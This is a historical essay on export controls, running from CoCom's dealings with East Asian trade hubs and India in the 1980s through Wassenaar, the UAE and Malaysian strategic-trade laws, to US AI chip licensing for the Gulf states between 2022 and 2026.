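Early in 1986, a delegation from the National Academies visited Japan, which belonged to CoCom, and South Korea, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, which did not. By then, many Europeans worried more about East Asia than about the neutral countries. The delegation was concerned that an enormous volume of goods passed through Singapore and Hong Kong on its way elsewhere, and that South Korean companies had begun to make computers and memory chips of types that CoCom controlled. Of the four economies outside CoCom, only Hong Kong, a British colony, had a working system of controls on civilian goods.

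The delegation concluded that diverters could ship through Singapore, and to a lesser extent Hong Kong, "with virtual impunity". The risk of diversion was greatest for goods from CoCom members other than the United States, because those governments did not require permission for re-exports. Japan sold heavily to both ports and made little or no attempt to learn where its goods went next.

This was a judgement about opportunity, because the delegation heard little about specific cases and could not compare the problem with Europe's. The people it asked usually blamed other places. The Japanese and Koreans pointed to Hong Kong and Singapore, Hong Kong residents to Singapore and Indonesia, and Singaporeans to India. Another National Academies delegation toured the region in February 1990 and again heard people in each place blame their neighbours.

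Locally made goods were mainly a concern for the future. Everywhere it went, the 1986 delegation found computers and microelectronics on open sale that were at least as advanced as the less sensitive goods on CoCom's lists. Some came from CoCom countries, others were local copies or unbranded products. Few locally made dual-use goods were going directly to the Soviet bloc, but the delegation expected several of these economies to make much more advanced technology soon. Each new product would make it harder for CoCom to keep controlling similar goods. By 1990, shops on Hong Kong street corners were selling controlled 386 computer technology.

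American companies in the region mostly regarded export controls as an expensive nuisance. Licences for Asian countries outside CoCom commonly took three months. A 1985 survey by the American Business Council in Singapore found no evidence that its members had lost business, though they were increasingly worried about missed opportunities. Individual firms, however, reported losses to the National Academies. One estimated that it had lost $8.6 million in sales to India and China, and a Korean buyer had turned to a German laser supplier after repeated delays. These accounts came anonymously from people who wanted looser rules, so the survey is probably the better guide to the overall effect.

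Many of the same companies conceded that a competitor or diverter could get around the controls with a little ingenuity. If so, the delays mainly affected the firms that applied.

### Singapore: certificates without inspection

Trade was unusually important to Singapore. According to Country Studies' *Foreign Trade*, its imports and exports, including re-exports, came to S$167.3 billion in 1988, more than three times its gross domestic product. Country Studies also describes trade, banking and shipping ties with the Soviet Union, and says Singapore's main export to that country was the repair of Soviet ships. In May 1987 The Business Times (1987) reported that the government's Trade Development Board was preparing a mission to Moscow.

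The National Academies found that Singapore had no wish to help the Soviet bloc obtain high technology, but little willingness to slow trade to prevent it. The government controlled only exports of munitions and explosives. Officials maintained that they issued import certificates and delivery verifications and could track goods through the port. After persistent questioning, the delegation concluded that this system was "largely mythical". Companies rarely applied for certificates, the government did not enforce the procedure, and many American firms in Singapore had never heard of it.

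The exporting countries were not checking very carefully either. Japanese officials told the same delegation that every application to export a listed item had to include an import certificate from the buyer's government. This is hard to reconcile with Japan's large sales to Singapore if companies there seldom requested certificates. The American customs attaché responsible for Singapore worked from Bangkok and also covered Thailand and Malaysia.

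By then the United States had given Singapore a draft memorandum covering all technology at CoCom's level, whatever its origin. The delegation did not see the terms, but a Singapore business newspaper published the objections to them during the visit, and the visitors did not think the timing was a coincidence. One objection was that the draft would restrict goods that Singapore was only beginning to make and that buyers could easily get elsewhere. Another was that it would commit the government to monitoring transshipments, for which it had neither the staff nor the legal authority. A third was that Singapore would be accepting stricter terms than India, which had agreed to control only technology of American origin and which some Singaporeans blamed for diversion. The last was that the Americans were treating Singapore as a significant diverter without offering better treatment if it signed.

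The two governments reached an understanding in 1987, and on 21 October the US government announced two licensing benefits for Singapore, one for less sensitive goods and one for sales to government agencies. There is little evidence of what Singapore promised in return. It appears to have agreed to make the import certificates and delivery verifications work, at least for American goods. Singapore is unlikely to have accepted full control of re-exports and of its own products, because it had no general law on strategic exports until 2002.

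The benefits Singapore received support this reading, because none of them relaxed control over re-exports and they did not include an enhanced distribution licence. Singapore could not account for the goods that passed through its port, so the Americans had good reason to keep reviewing sales of more advanced goods individually.

Five days before the announcement, The Business Times reported that American controls had stalled the Singapore Soviet Shipping Company's attempt to buy an advanced computer from IBM. The new licences were unlikely to help such a buyer, which was not a government agency and had an obvious Soviet connection. The case also shows that American licensing could stop a sale in Singapore without the Singapore government's help, as long as the supplier was American and applied for a licence.

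Singapore kept its position on transit. In a conversation recorded by the British High Commission in Singapore, probably in the early 1990s, a Singaporean official discussed a case involving Libya and chemical weapons. He said that a major transshipment port could not possibly monitor every shipment, and asked other governments to act against the source country instead. Although a port knows less about a sealed crate than the government that licensed its export, only the port has a chance to stop the goods if the source country has been deceived about their destination.

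### Malaysia: controls left to foreign companies

Malaysia was one of the world's largest exporters of semiconductors but had little semiconductor industry of its own. American, Japanese and a few European companies imported the materials into nine free-trade zones, assembled the components there and exported them. The National Academies found that these companies operated with almost complete freedom.

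The government restricted trade with Israel and South Africa, so it knew how to run controls for political reasons. It had no controls for national security, and did not regulate exports of semiconductors or the machines used to make them. Enforcement had not become an issue because the multinationals decided where all the advanced technology went.

An American company with a valuable distribution licence had strong reasons to watch its own shipments. But this arrangement gave the Malaysian authorities no way to check whether it did, and would not cover Malaysian firms that learned to make controlled goods. The government hoped for such firms and had set up a research institute, MIMOS, to design specialised chips, with $1 million from the Japanese company NEC. Observers doubted that the institute would succeed.

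Malaysia was on CoCom's list of countries to approach, and the United States had taken the lead there, as in Singapore and South Korea. But Malaysia was not on the list of countries that had received cooperation benefits by the end of 1990. The Americans had less to gain from an agreement while foreign companies controlled the technology, and the Malaysians told their visitors that they would view anything impeding exports "with extreme disfavor".

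### South Korea: an agreement that waited two years

South Korea had better reasons than Singapore to want strict controls. It faced a communist enemy that the Soviet Union armed, did almost no direct trade with the Soviets, and allowed no official Soviet presence. Its defence ministry controlled military exports and accepted American re-export conditions on them, though the two governments had differed over Korean arms shipments to the Middle East. Korean officials questioned the delegation sharply about American-made Hughes helicopters that had reached North Korea through West Germany, a CoCom member.

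Korea had no formal controls on civilian technology in 1986. Officials said it needed none because the country made no dual-use goods of military importance. Yet a few of the conglomerates that dominated the economy were already producing high-density memory chips and 16-bit microcomputers in volume, and CoCom controlled some of these products. A Korean source told the National Academies that Korea treated civilian technology differently from arms for commercial reasons, because buyers of civilian technology could easily go elsewhere, while arms sellers had more bargaining power than their buyers.

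South Korea signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, according to the National Academies. The reasons for the delay are unclear. The country was moving from military rule to democracy, and the president's party lost its parliamentary majority in the April 1988 elections, which may have slowed ratification. Finland had avoided the need for a parliamentary vote in 1987 by exchanging confidential letters.

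The delay also postponed Korea's rewards. The US government planned to give Korea two benefits in late 1990: faster licence decisions and the general licence for sales to government agencies. Any others would depend on how well Korea carried out the agreement. Three years after signing, Korea was due to receive about as much as Singapore had been given within months.

The Americans had wanted the memorandum to cover Korean-made goods as well as re-exports. This would go further than Finland's letters and would affect companies trying to catch up with Japan. But in February 1990 officials at Korea's trade ministry told visitors from the National Academies that Korean products were "low tech" and so not subject to controls. The visitors were not sure that the officials had seriously considered how the agreement would affect Korean exports. Parliament had ratified the memorandum, but foreign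 ministry officials indicated that talks on Section 5(k) treatment were less advanced than earlier claims had suggested.

Taiwan's officials said much the same. One ministry bureau said exports of machine tools already followed CoCom-like rules, while a working group from several ministries said Taiwan had no control list yet and produced no high-tech goods to put on one. The delegation then visited Acer, which was making 386 computers and expected to produce the more powerful 486 by the end of the year. The delegation found detailed plans for controls in both Korea and Taiwan, but often little sign that anyone was carrying them out.

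Some Korean officials wanted to join CoCom instead of only signing an agreement with Washington. Membership would have given Korea a say over the rules, which neither Singapore nor the European neutrals had. Korea could have pressed the other members to add North Korea to the proscribed countries and argued for decontrolling the goods it wanted to sell. It would also have gained recognition as an advanced country. Korean membership fitted a proposal in the National Academies' 1987 study for a community of countries with common controls towards the East and freer trade among themselves. The community would in time include industrialising countries outside CoCom.

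### Hong Kong: CoCom's rules under British rule

Singapore and Korea negotiated their obligations, whereas Hong Kong, as a British territory, applied CoCom's rules. Its published control schedule reproduced the embargo list. The local Trade Department licensed exports to most destinations but sent applications for China and the Soviet bloc to London, 239 of them in 1983 and 457 in 1985.

The law required an import record and an export licence for cargo that moved from one ship to another. It also covered goods that traders stored in Hong Kong and often split into smaller lots before re-exporting. But officials did not examine cargo that stayed on the same ship, or that spent time in a bonded warehouse before returning to it. The authorities could issue a "direction order" forbidding an item to go beyond Hong Kong without the original exporter's permission. As of 1986, they had never used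 one against goods in transit, and the Americans had apparently never asked them to.

American consular officials considered the Hong Kong authorities fully cooperative. Both sides complained that they spent too much time chasing ordinary products bound for China, which CoCom had treated more leniently since 1985. In 1986 customs had only 14 full-time investigators, with 300 officers doing spot checks part-time. By 1990, according to the National Academies, 300 officers were checking strategic goods and 200 more worked on prosecutions. Hong Kong brought 103 prosecutions between 1985 and 1989, but only two led to prison sentences, and a convicted firm could continue exporting.

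Many of those cases concerned computers sent to Macao, a short boat trip away. Portugal, a CoCom member, administered Macao, but the territory had no export controls and goods flowed freely from there into China. Traders could therefore use it to avoid Hong Kong's inspectors. Hong Kong's Trade Department issued 290,000 export licences in 1988, including 9,000 for China and none for any other controlled destination. These figures leave out the smuggling through Macao, because smugglers did not apply for licences.

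The United States did not give Hong Kong the same licensing treatment as Britain, even though Hong Kong was under British rule. British Embassy Washington's *Hong Kong Export Controls* (1992) records the final drafting of letters among the American, British and Hong Kong governments about the colony's controls. The American changes came from Allan Wendt, who had also handled the Finnish letters of 1987. In May 1992, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports to Hong Kong* (1992) introduced faster licensing, a general licence for sales to government agencies and easier re-export to China. Hong Kong had followed CoCom's rules all along, but it received these benefits after Switzerland, which had obtained them in 1987 despite refusing to join CoCom.

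### India and the Cray supercomputer

India was a more difficult partner than any of the trading ports. It was a leader of the non-aligned movement, bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union, and traded with it in rupees. But India also wanted American computers, and the United States hoped that supplying them would make India less dependent on the Soviet Union. The two governments agreed on a memorandum on sensitive technology in late 1984 and completed the procedures for carrying it out in 1985.

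India agreed to protect technology of American origin, but the memorandum did not cover Indian products or goods from other CoCom countries. These limits suited the Indian government, which could present the arrangement as a condition of buying American goods and still refuse to join an embargo of the Soviet Union. The Americans would soon ask Singapore for much that the memorandum left out.

American licensing had been slow during the talks. One business source told the National Academies that the delays had cost American exporters hundreds of millions of dollars and let a Norwegian firm take a large share of the Indian computer market. The firm also formed a joint venture with the Indian government. The source had an interest in exaggerating the loss. Norway belonged to CoCom, so American pressure on India had apparently benefited a company in an allied country.

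The most difficult sale under the memorandum was of a supercomputer. India wanted a Cray X-MP/24, from the American company Cray Research, to forecast the monsoon. Simulating the atmosphere requires calculations similar to those used to design nuclear weapons, and such a machine can also help break codes. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so American officials worried about India's own use of the machine as well as possible Soviet access to it. In 1987 the Reagan administration offered the less powerful X-MP/14, which had one processor instead of two, and India accepted.

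The safeguards restricted who could use the computer and for what. India was to use it for weather and related agricultural research, and not for nuclear or military work. By most accounts, people from the Soviet bloc were to have no access, and Cray employees stayed at the site in New Delhi to oversee the computer's operation.

These conditions were much more intrusive than a delivery verification. Sweden's annual inspections could establish that an imported computer was still in its room, but someone could misuse a supercomputer without moving it. The Americans needed to know who was running programs on it and what the programs did. Even a supervisor on site might have trouble telling one complicated simulation from another. There is little public evidence of how strictly anyone enforced the conditions, so the sale alone does not show that they worked.

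India accepted them partly because it had few alternatives. American and Japanese companies dominated the supercomputer market, and the National Academies noted that the two governments had agreed to control the sale and use of such machines. India could not turn to Norway as it had for ordinary computers. In 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to develop its own supercomputers and become less dependent on American permission, much as Swedish firms had designed American parts out of their products. The centre completed its first machine in 1991.

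### Trade, security and non-alignment

Singapore's published objections to the American draft were about costs, competitors and what the country would get in return. None concerned neutrality, whereas Sweden and Switzerland had worried that open cooperation would make their neutrality less believable. The newspaper article grouped export controls with disputes over textiles, intellectual property and American tariff preferences for developing countries, and criticized Washington for making repeated demands on all of them without offering trade-offs.

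The visiting Americans explained that their government handled national security controls separately from trade policy. Officials in most of the countries they visited found this incomprehensible. Their confusion is understandable, since the same government was seeking concessions on both and could affect the same companies by withholding either licences or tariff preferences. In January 1987 Washington had confirmed Singapore's preferences because of its cooperation on intellectual property and its record on trade, but it then withdrew them, effective January 1989. There is no sign that export controls caused this decision, but it gave Singapore reason to doubt that rewards from Washington would last.

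Investment also gave the Americans influence. Singapore wanted foreign companies to bring research as well as assembly work, and Malaysia offered them generous tax concessions. Governments and businesses across the region told the National Academies that they preferred American technology and investment to Japanese, partly because Japanese firms were reluctant to share what they knew. But they still bought from Japan when it suited them, and people in Singapore warned that further licensing delays would send more orders to Japan and Europe.

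Fear of losing trade explains less about South Korea and India. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and did not want advanced technology to reach North Korea, so it had its own security interest in controls. India's concern with non-alignment was closer to the European neutrals' position. India accepted close supervision of one American computer in New Delhi, but its memorandum left it free to sell Indian technology to Moscow.

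## 1990–2010: new members after CoCom, and export laws in the trade hubs

In June 1990, as communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed, CoCom's members agreed to give Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland special treatment in some areas. The National Academies reported that other target countries could eventually expect the same if they posed less of a threat and protected the technology they imported. CoCom had offered the neutrals much the same exchange in the 1980s. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland were by then recognised as cooperating countries, but they still had no vote on what the control lists contained.

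### From cooperating country to founding member

CoCom's 17 members agreed in The Hague on 16 November 1993 to close the organisation, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, the members kept using CoCom's lists nationally while they designed a successor, provisionally called the "New Forum". Six cooperating countries joined in 1994: Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. Russia and four Central European states followed in September 1995. South Korea, where some officials had hoped to join CoCom, joined in April 1996. The 33 founding members put the new control lists into effect on 1 November 1996.

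Sweden and Switzerland had stayed out of CoCom because it was an embargo against one side in the Cold War. Wassenaar's members, which include Russia, control conventional arms and dual-use goods to protect regional and international stability. A Swiss minister could defend membership in public, unlike the oral agreement of 1951. Austria, which had once called its controls "autonomous" to avoid accepting CoCom's lists, hosted the new secretariat. Austria, Finland and Sweden had also joined the European Union in 1995, so they had less reason to keep their distance from the West.

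Wassenaar also required less of its members than CoCom, where a single government could block another's sale of an embargoed item. Under Wassenaar's "national discretion", the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* explains, each country decides on its own exports and no other country can veto them. Members agree on common lists by consensus, and each then grants or refuses licences under its own law. They tell each other about certain approvals and refusals, but one member may still sell what another has just refused to sell.

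In December 2000 the members agreed to study a proposal that would make a government consult before approving an export that another member had denied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American controls on dual-use goods, records this in *Strategic Trade and Foreign Policy Controls*. It also mentions separate American talks with Switzerland about machine tools in August and September 2001. The former neutrals had joined the system, but the United States still had to negotiate with them individually about the products it cared about most.

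### Why the hubs stayed outside

Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) did not join the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, members must run fully effective export controls and act in accordance with the main non-proliferation agreements. In 1996 none of the three had a general law on strategic exports, and they don't seem to have been eager to qualify. According to Lieggi and Sabatini's *Malaysia's Export Control Law*, most Southeast Asian governments long viewed the international regimes with suspicion, and Malaysia expected controls to slow its growth. In the UAE, the American embassy looked for an export control law in 1992 and found none. Later in the decade, a US official told the Wisconsin Project, which published *Dubai*, that the country did have some controls, meant for such things as stolen cars, drugs and precious art.

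These ports became the main concern partly because the buyers had changed. The Soviet Union had wanted computers, machine tools and copper for a vast economy. Iran, Libya and North Korea wanted specialised parts for nuclear and missile programmes, often in quantities small enough to go unnoticed in a busy port.

The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold the means to make nuclear weapons, and it showed how well smuggling through trade hubs could work. The Wisconsin Project's *Twenty Five Years of Transshipments Through the United Arab Emirates* describes the Emirates as the network's headquarters. Khan's closest aide, a Sri Lankan named B. S. A. Tahir, worked from Malaysia. Lieggi and Sabatini recount that one company there supplied aluminium rotors for 200 basic centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and that another, SCOPE, made parts for a more advanced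 model. The network sent parts through Dubai to hide their destination. In 2003 the authorities intercepted a large shipment on its way to Libya, in containers that bore a Malaysian company's label.

In CoCom's terms, the centrifuge parts were indigenous exports from Malaysia and re-exports from the UAE, and neither country had a law against either kind of export. Malaysia relied on foreign multinationals to control exports, which did not help once a local firm could make such parts to order.

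The case also changed what outsiders could demand. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, including goods that only pass through its territory. In 1951 Sweden and Switzerland could say they had no duty to restrict their trade, but after 2004 a government could not say this, at least about these goods, without admitting a breach of its obligations.

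### Singapore: the law that the UAE copied

American officials had been paying Singapore more attention before it passed its Strategic Goods (Control) Act in 2002. Singaporean officials attended a BIS conference on transshipment in San Diego in November 2000, and during 2001 officials from the two countries met repeatedly about American rules on powerful computers and encryption. The Act came before the Libyan shipment and Resolution 1540, so neither can explain why Singapore passed it.

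Singapore's act covers exports, re-exports, transit and transshipment (moving cargo from one ship to another). It gives customs officers legal grounds to hold a suspicious cargo after a tip, grounds that Austrian officers had often lacked in the 1980s. Singapore had long objected that a major port could not monitor every shipment, but a law on transit does not require it to.

At first the act applied to a fairly short list of goods. US Embassy Abu Dhabi's *Successful US* (2007), a cable to Washington, mentions that Singapore would add more than 1,000 items in January 2008, including goods from the Wassenaar and missile-technology lists. For its first five years, then, the law covered cargo in transit but left out many of the dual-use goods that Wassenaar's members controlled.

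Patricia McNerney, the acting US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, told an audience in Dubai that Hong Kong and Singapore were models of how to control trade without disrupting legitimate business, according to a cable published by Scoop. In 2008 the UAE's interior minister complained to the American ambassador that his government had to stop shipments that could have been intercepted in Singapore or other "advanced" ports. The minister had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but the ambassador replied only that the UAE was often the most feasible place to act. Neither McNerney's praise nor the minister's complaint establishes how much Singapore was intercepting.

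### The United Arab Emirates: a threat and a law

American officials visited the UAE twice in 2001 to discuss export controls, and Emirati officials came to Washington in April 2002 (Juster 2002, *Opening Remarks at the United States-UAE Executive Exchange*). More than four years later, the UAE still had no export control law. By then, BIS had restricted sales to Mayrow General Trading, a UAE company that it linked to electronic components used in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

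In prepared remarks on 14 December 2006, Christopher Padilla, the BIS official in charge of export administration, complained of an "alarming lack of export oversight" and warned that time for action was running short (Padilla 2006). ExportLawBlog's *BIS to UAE* reported that he went further in person, saying the United States would take unspecified steps if the UAE did not adopt and implement controls within months. An Emirati official called this "truly a surprising claim" and described cooperation as very close.

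Two months later, on 26 February, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Group C* (2007) made the threat specific by proposing a category for "destinations of diversion concern". BIS would consider how much cargo passed through a country, whether its controls were adequate, and whether its government was able and willing to help stop shipments. Exports to a listed country might need more licences and face stricter reviews, longer delays and more refusals. These measures would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong, as the Finnish licence freeze had in 1986.

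The notice named no country, but few readers doubted that it was aimed at the UAE. The Wisconsin Project (2007), which tracks the spread of weapons technology, urged BIS to make the UAE one of the first countries listed. The Emirati cabinet approved a draft law in March. On 12 March, when the comment period closed, the economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, said she was "very confident" that the law would keep the UAE out of the new category. Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007) reports that she also said her government had written it with the US Commerce Department. Citing the Financial Times, Burns's *UAE Moved From Naughty to Nice List* (2007) reports that within days Padilla told American officials the UAE would not be listed. The UAE government announced the finished law on 31 August.

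The threat seems to have ended the delay in adopting the law, but it probably did not start the drafting. The cabinet acted within weeks of the BIS notice, and the minister herself connected the law with escaping the list. But Issa Baddour, one of the drafters, told American visitors that September that the work had begun about three years earlier, with a national committee of some 20 public and private institutions. He mentioned Resolution 1540 and American-sponsored workshops, and said the drafters had copied the part on strategic goods from Singapore because both countries were regional trading hubs. Baddour had reason to present the law as his government's own initiative, yet it is hard to see how officials could have consulted that many institutions in the ten weeks or so between Padilla's speech and the BIS notice.

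European Sources Online's *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* instead attributes Emirati progress to the country's need to reassure suppliers to its planned nuclear power programme that their goods would not end up in neighbours' weapons programmes. The UAE published its nuclear energy policy in 2008, so this explanation fits the later improvements better than it fits the law itself.

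The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave up a good deal of leverage by sparing the UAE while Country Group C was still a draft, instead of making concessions in steps as American negotiators had done in the 1980s. It never put the category into effect. In 2008 it expanded the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and explained that this would avoid imposing requirements on "entire destinations". That spared honest traders but also removed most of the pressure on their government. In 2010 Congress created a category much like the one BIS had abandoned.

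### Enforcement in the Emirates

The UAE officials who had to apply the new law were starting from very little. At the September 2007 workshop they asked basic questions about how to organise licensing and were surprised by the number of licences the United States issued each year. They had adopted Singapore's old control list when Singapore was about to replace it. They asked Washington for advance notice of licensed American goods bound for the UAE or passing through it. This was a sensible request, because the UAE made few such goods and had few people who could recognise them.

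A confidential cable, US Embassy Abu Dhabi (2008), reports that the UAE was holding cargo from four interceptions and had sent back cargo from a fifth. Brigadier General Mohammed al-Qemzi, who led the Emirati side of a joint task force, acknowledged that most enforcement relied on American information. He complained that after his officers stopped a shipment, the Americans were slow to send the evidence the UAE needed to keep it or prosecute. The UAE had closed Mayrow and deported people involved in it. The Americans replied that one of those deported still appeared to be running an affiliated firm, and that another company had taken over Mayrow's business in a Dubai building.

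The UAE also struggled to prosecute violations of its export control law. When the first case reached court, an Emirati diplomat told the US embassy that sending it to trial was itself a success. A court dismissed a case about zirconium, a metal used in nuclear reactors, after the judge pointed out that the control list covered rods and the goods were a pipe. The prosecution was appealing in July 2009, according to US Embassy Abu Dhabi (2009). Almost two years after adopting the law, the UAE still had no implementing regulations or licensing authority. The law also did not cover goods that stayed on board a ship, unless officials already suspected a violation such as a breach of UN sanctions.

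Some of this was due to a shortage of staff and training, but the UAE also had reasons to move slowly. Iran was a large trading partner and a much stronger neighbour. The Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* suggests that Emirati leaders may have seen strict enforcement as abandoning their official non-involvement in the conflict between the United States and Iran. Sweden and Switzerland had a similar worry about being seen to take sides. Emirati officials also resisted publicising prosecutions because it might harm relations in the region. Iran applied pressure too. After American intelligence agencies published a less alarming assessment of Iran's nuclear programme, al-Qemzi said, Iranian officials asked why the UAE was still stopping material "when the CIA has cleared us".

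By July 2010, the UAE had halted shipments, shut down companies and acted against individuals, according to testimony in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Transshipment and Diversion* (2010). One congressman put the number of closed firms at 40. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department argued that these actions mattered more than the paperwork. The subcommittee's chairman, Brad Sherman, was unconvinced because the regulations under the UAE's export law were still awaiting approval three years after it passed. Both had a point, since Emirati security officials could stop a cargo when told about it, but the country had no working system to make traders apply for permission.

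Nobody had a good measure of how much still got through. In a conversation recorded in US Embassy Abu Dhabi's *Export Control Update* (2008), the diplomat who had welcomed the first trial estimated that for every shipment the two governments discussed, another 100 were probably going ahead. The figure was part of a complaint about China and other source countries, not a count. American end-use checks provide firmer numbers. *US Alarmed as Some Exports Veer Off* (2008), a press article reposted on Snuffysmith's Blog, reports that in nearly 40 percent of one US official's inspections over four years, goods were missing or the recipient would not cooperate. Inspectors tend to choose suspicious buyers, so this is not the share of all trade that was diverted. Most of the checks probably took place before the law, and there is no comparable figure for the years after it. In 2010 the United States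 still had only one full-time officer in the country for this work.

The UAE's legal coverage later improved. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *United Arab Emirates Export Control Information*, the country applies the lists of all four international regimes, including in free zones, but requires consent for transit only for nuclear-related goods. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS moved the UAE into a favoured country group in July 2026, almost two decades after proposing a category for countries like the UAE.

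### Malaysia: a law a week before the summit

In its 2004 report to the UN on Resolution 1540, Malaysia acknowledged it had no comprehensive controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction, but said it needed no help carrying out the resolution. It began work on a law in 2005, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*, and later accepted American, European and Japanese assistance. Progress was so slow that in February 2009 the American ambassador, James Keith, said publicly that Malaysia needed political will.

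American prosecutors added to the pressure. From August 2008, they won charges, convictions or sentences in at least six cases of US military technology moving through Malaysia. Typically, a buyer misled an American firm about the end user, received the goods in Malaysia and sent them on to Iran.

Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act on 5 April 2010, a week before Prime Minister Najib Razak was due at President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. Sherman told the House subcommittee that the law was reportedly a condition of Najib's invitation. The Malaysian government denied any connection (Arms Control Wonk 2010), and its trade ministry attributes the act to Resolution 1540. The resolution explains why Malaysia needed a law, but hardly explains the timing. Najib wanted warmer relations with the United States, and lax export controls stood in the way. He also got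 a separate meeting with Obama on 12 April. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*, thought he probably did not want to arrive empty-handed. Malaysia thus acted for a diplomatic reward, whereas the UAE had been trying to avoid a penalty, but both had been drafting their laws for years before the deadline.

The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) covers export, transshipment, transit and brokering, along with other activities that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Brokering means arranging a sale between others, so the law could apply to a middleman like Tahir even if the goods never passed through Malaysia. Offenders face at least five years in prison, or life imprisonment or execution if their actions cause deaths. Malaysia later used the act to require permits for AI chips.

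Severe penalties were of little use if officials would not stop a shipment. Diplomats in Malaysia told Lieggi and Sabatini that many people in the system would hesitate to block high-technology exports without clear proof of a weapons purpose. Such proof is rarely available for a dual-use item, as the zirconium case in the UAE had shown.

### Where the traffic went

Smugglers' choice of route is the best evidence that enforcement changed their behaviour. Lieggi and Sabatini found that Malaysian ports became noticeably more popular with traffickers after Dubai tightened its controls. A congressman at the 2010 hearing cited a 2006 case in which an Iranian agent gave up on Istanbul as a transfer point because the Turkish authorities might cause difficulties. Van Diepen said that the UAE had attracted this business only after other places restricted it, and he expected the traffickers to move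 on again.

Changing routes takes smugglers time and money and can expose them to people they do not know, so diverting them does some good. But a fall in suspicious cargo at Dubai does not mean that less was reaching Iran. The UAE's own interceptions did not necessarily keep goods from Iran either. Early in 2008, it sent back a consignment of aluminium tubes and plates found on an Iranian ship. The Emirati authorities would not let the cargo continue to Iran, but felt that they could not hold it any longer without more evidence from the Americans. They returned it to Malaysia, which would have no export control law for another two years.

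## 2022–2026: AI chip licences for the Gulf states

On 7 October 2022, BIS began requiring licences for sales to China of the chips best suited to training AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, and American officials feared that Chinese developers would use such models for weapons design, cyber-espionage and military planning. The American company Nvidia designed most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan made them with equipment that relied on American technology. No country outside the controls could sell China equivalent chips, whereas Sweden had once been able to sell equivalent ball bearings, so the main worry was that buyers in other countries would re-export the chips to China.

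A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement beyond China to countries the agency considered a diversion risk, as Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* explains. The agency used its existing country lists, including Country Group D:4, which covers countries of concern for missile technology and at the time included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

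Gulf buyers could still apply for licences, but *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes the effect as a bar on Nvidia's best chips. It attributes the restrictions to the deep ties that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had built with Chinese technology firms, often because the Americans had hesitated to work with the two countries. Flagship projects stopped or slowed, and Chinese suppliers stepped in with AI platforms with few conditions attached.

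Gulf buyers could resell chips to China, but a Chinese company could also use the chips remotely, by sending its data and programs to a data centre in Abu Dhabi and getting a trained model back. The delivery verification would still be accurate, and an inspector would find every chip in place. The Americans had faced this problem on a small scale with the Cray supercomputer in New Delhi, where Cray's own staff stayed on site.

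Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The rule made it harder for a Chinese cloud company to equip its own data centre in the Gulf, but it could still rent computing power from another provider.

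### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes, and eased or capped sales according to the destination and the buyer. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to large clusters of chips.

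The United States and 18 close partners, including Sweden, Finland, Ireland, South Korea and Taiwan, were in the top group and could buy chips almost freely. Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, were in the bottom group and could buy almost none. Every other country was in the middle group, including the Gulf states, India, Malaysia, Israel, Switzerland, Austria and Singapore.

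BIS capped sales to the middle group by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each middle-group country could import chips totalling up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap.

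A government could double its country's cap to about 100,000 H100s by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. Section 5(k) had offered a similar exchange four decades earlier, but under it a country would be treated like a CoCom member rather than given a larger quota.

Data centre operators could obtain their own approvals. A company based in the United States or another top-group country could become a "universal" verified end user and build in most of the world without separate licences. It could place no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25 percent outside the top group, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. An operator based in the middle group could apply for "national" status, which allowed up to about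 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. Both kinds of operator had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and reporting.

Switzerland was in the middle group even though it had received as many American licensing benefits as Finland by 1989 and, like Austria, had helped to found the Wassenaar Arrangement. NATO membership does not explain the division either. Sweden and Finland had since joined the alliance, but Ireland, which is not a member, was also in the top group, and Poland and Portugal, which are members, were in the middle one.

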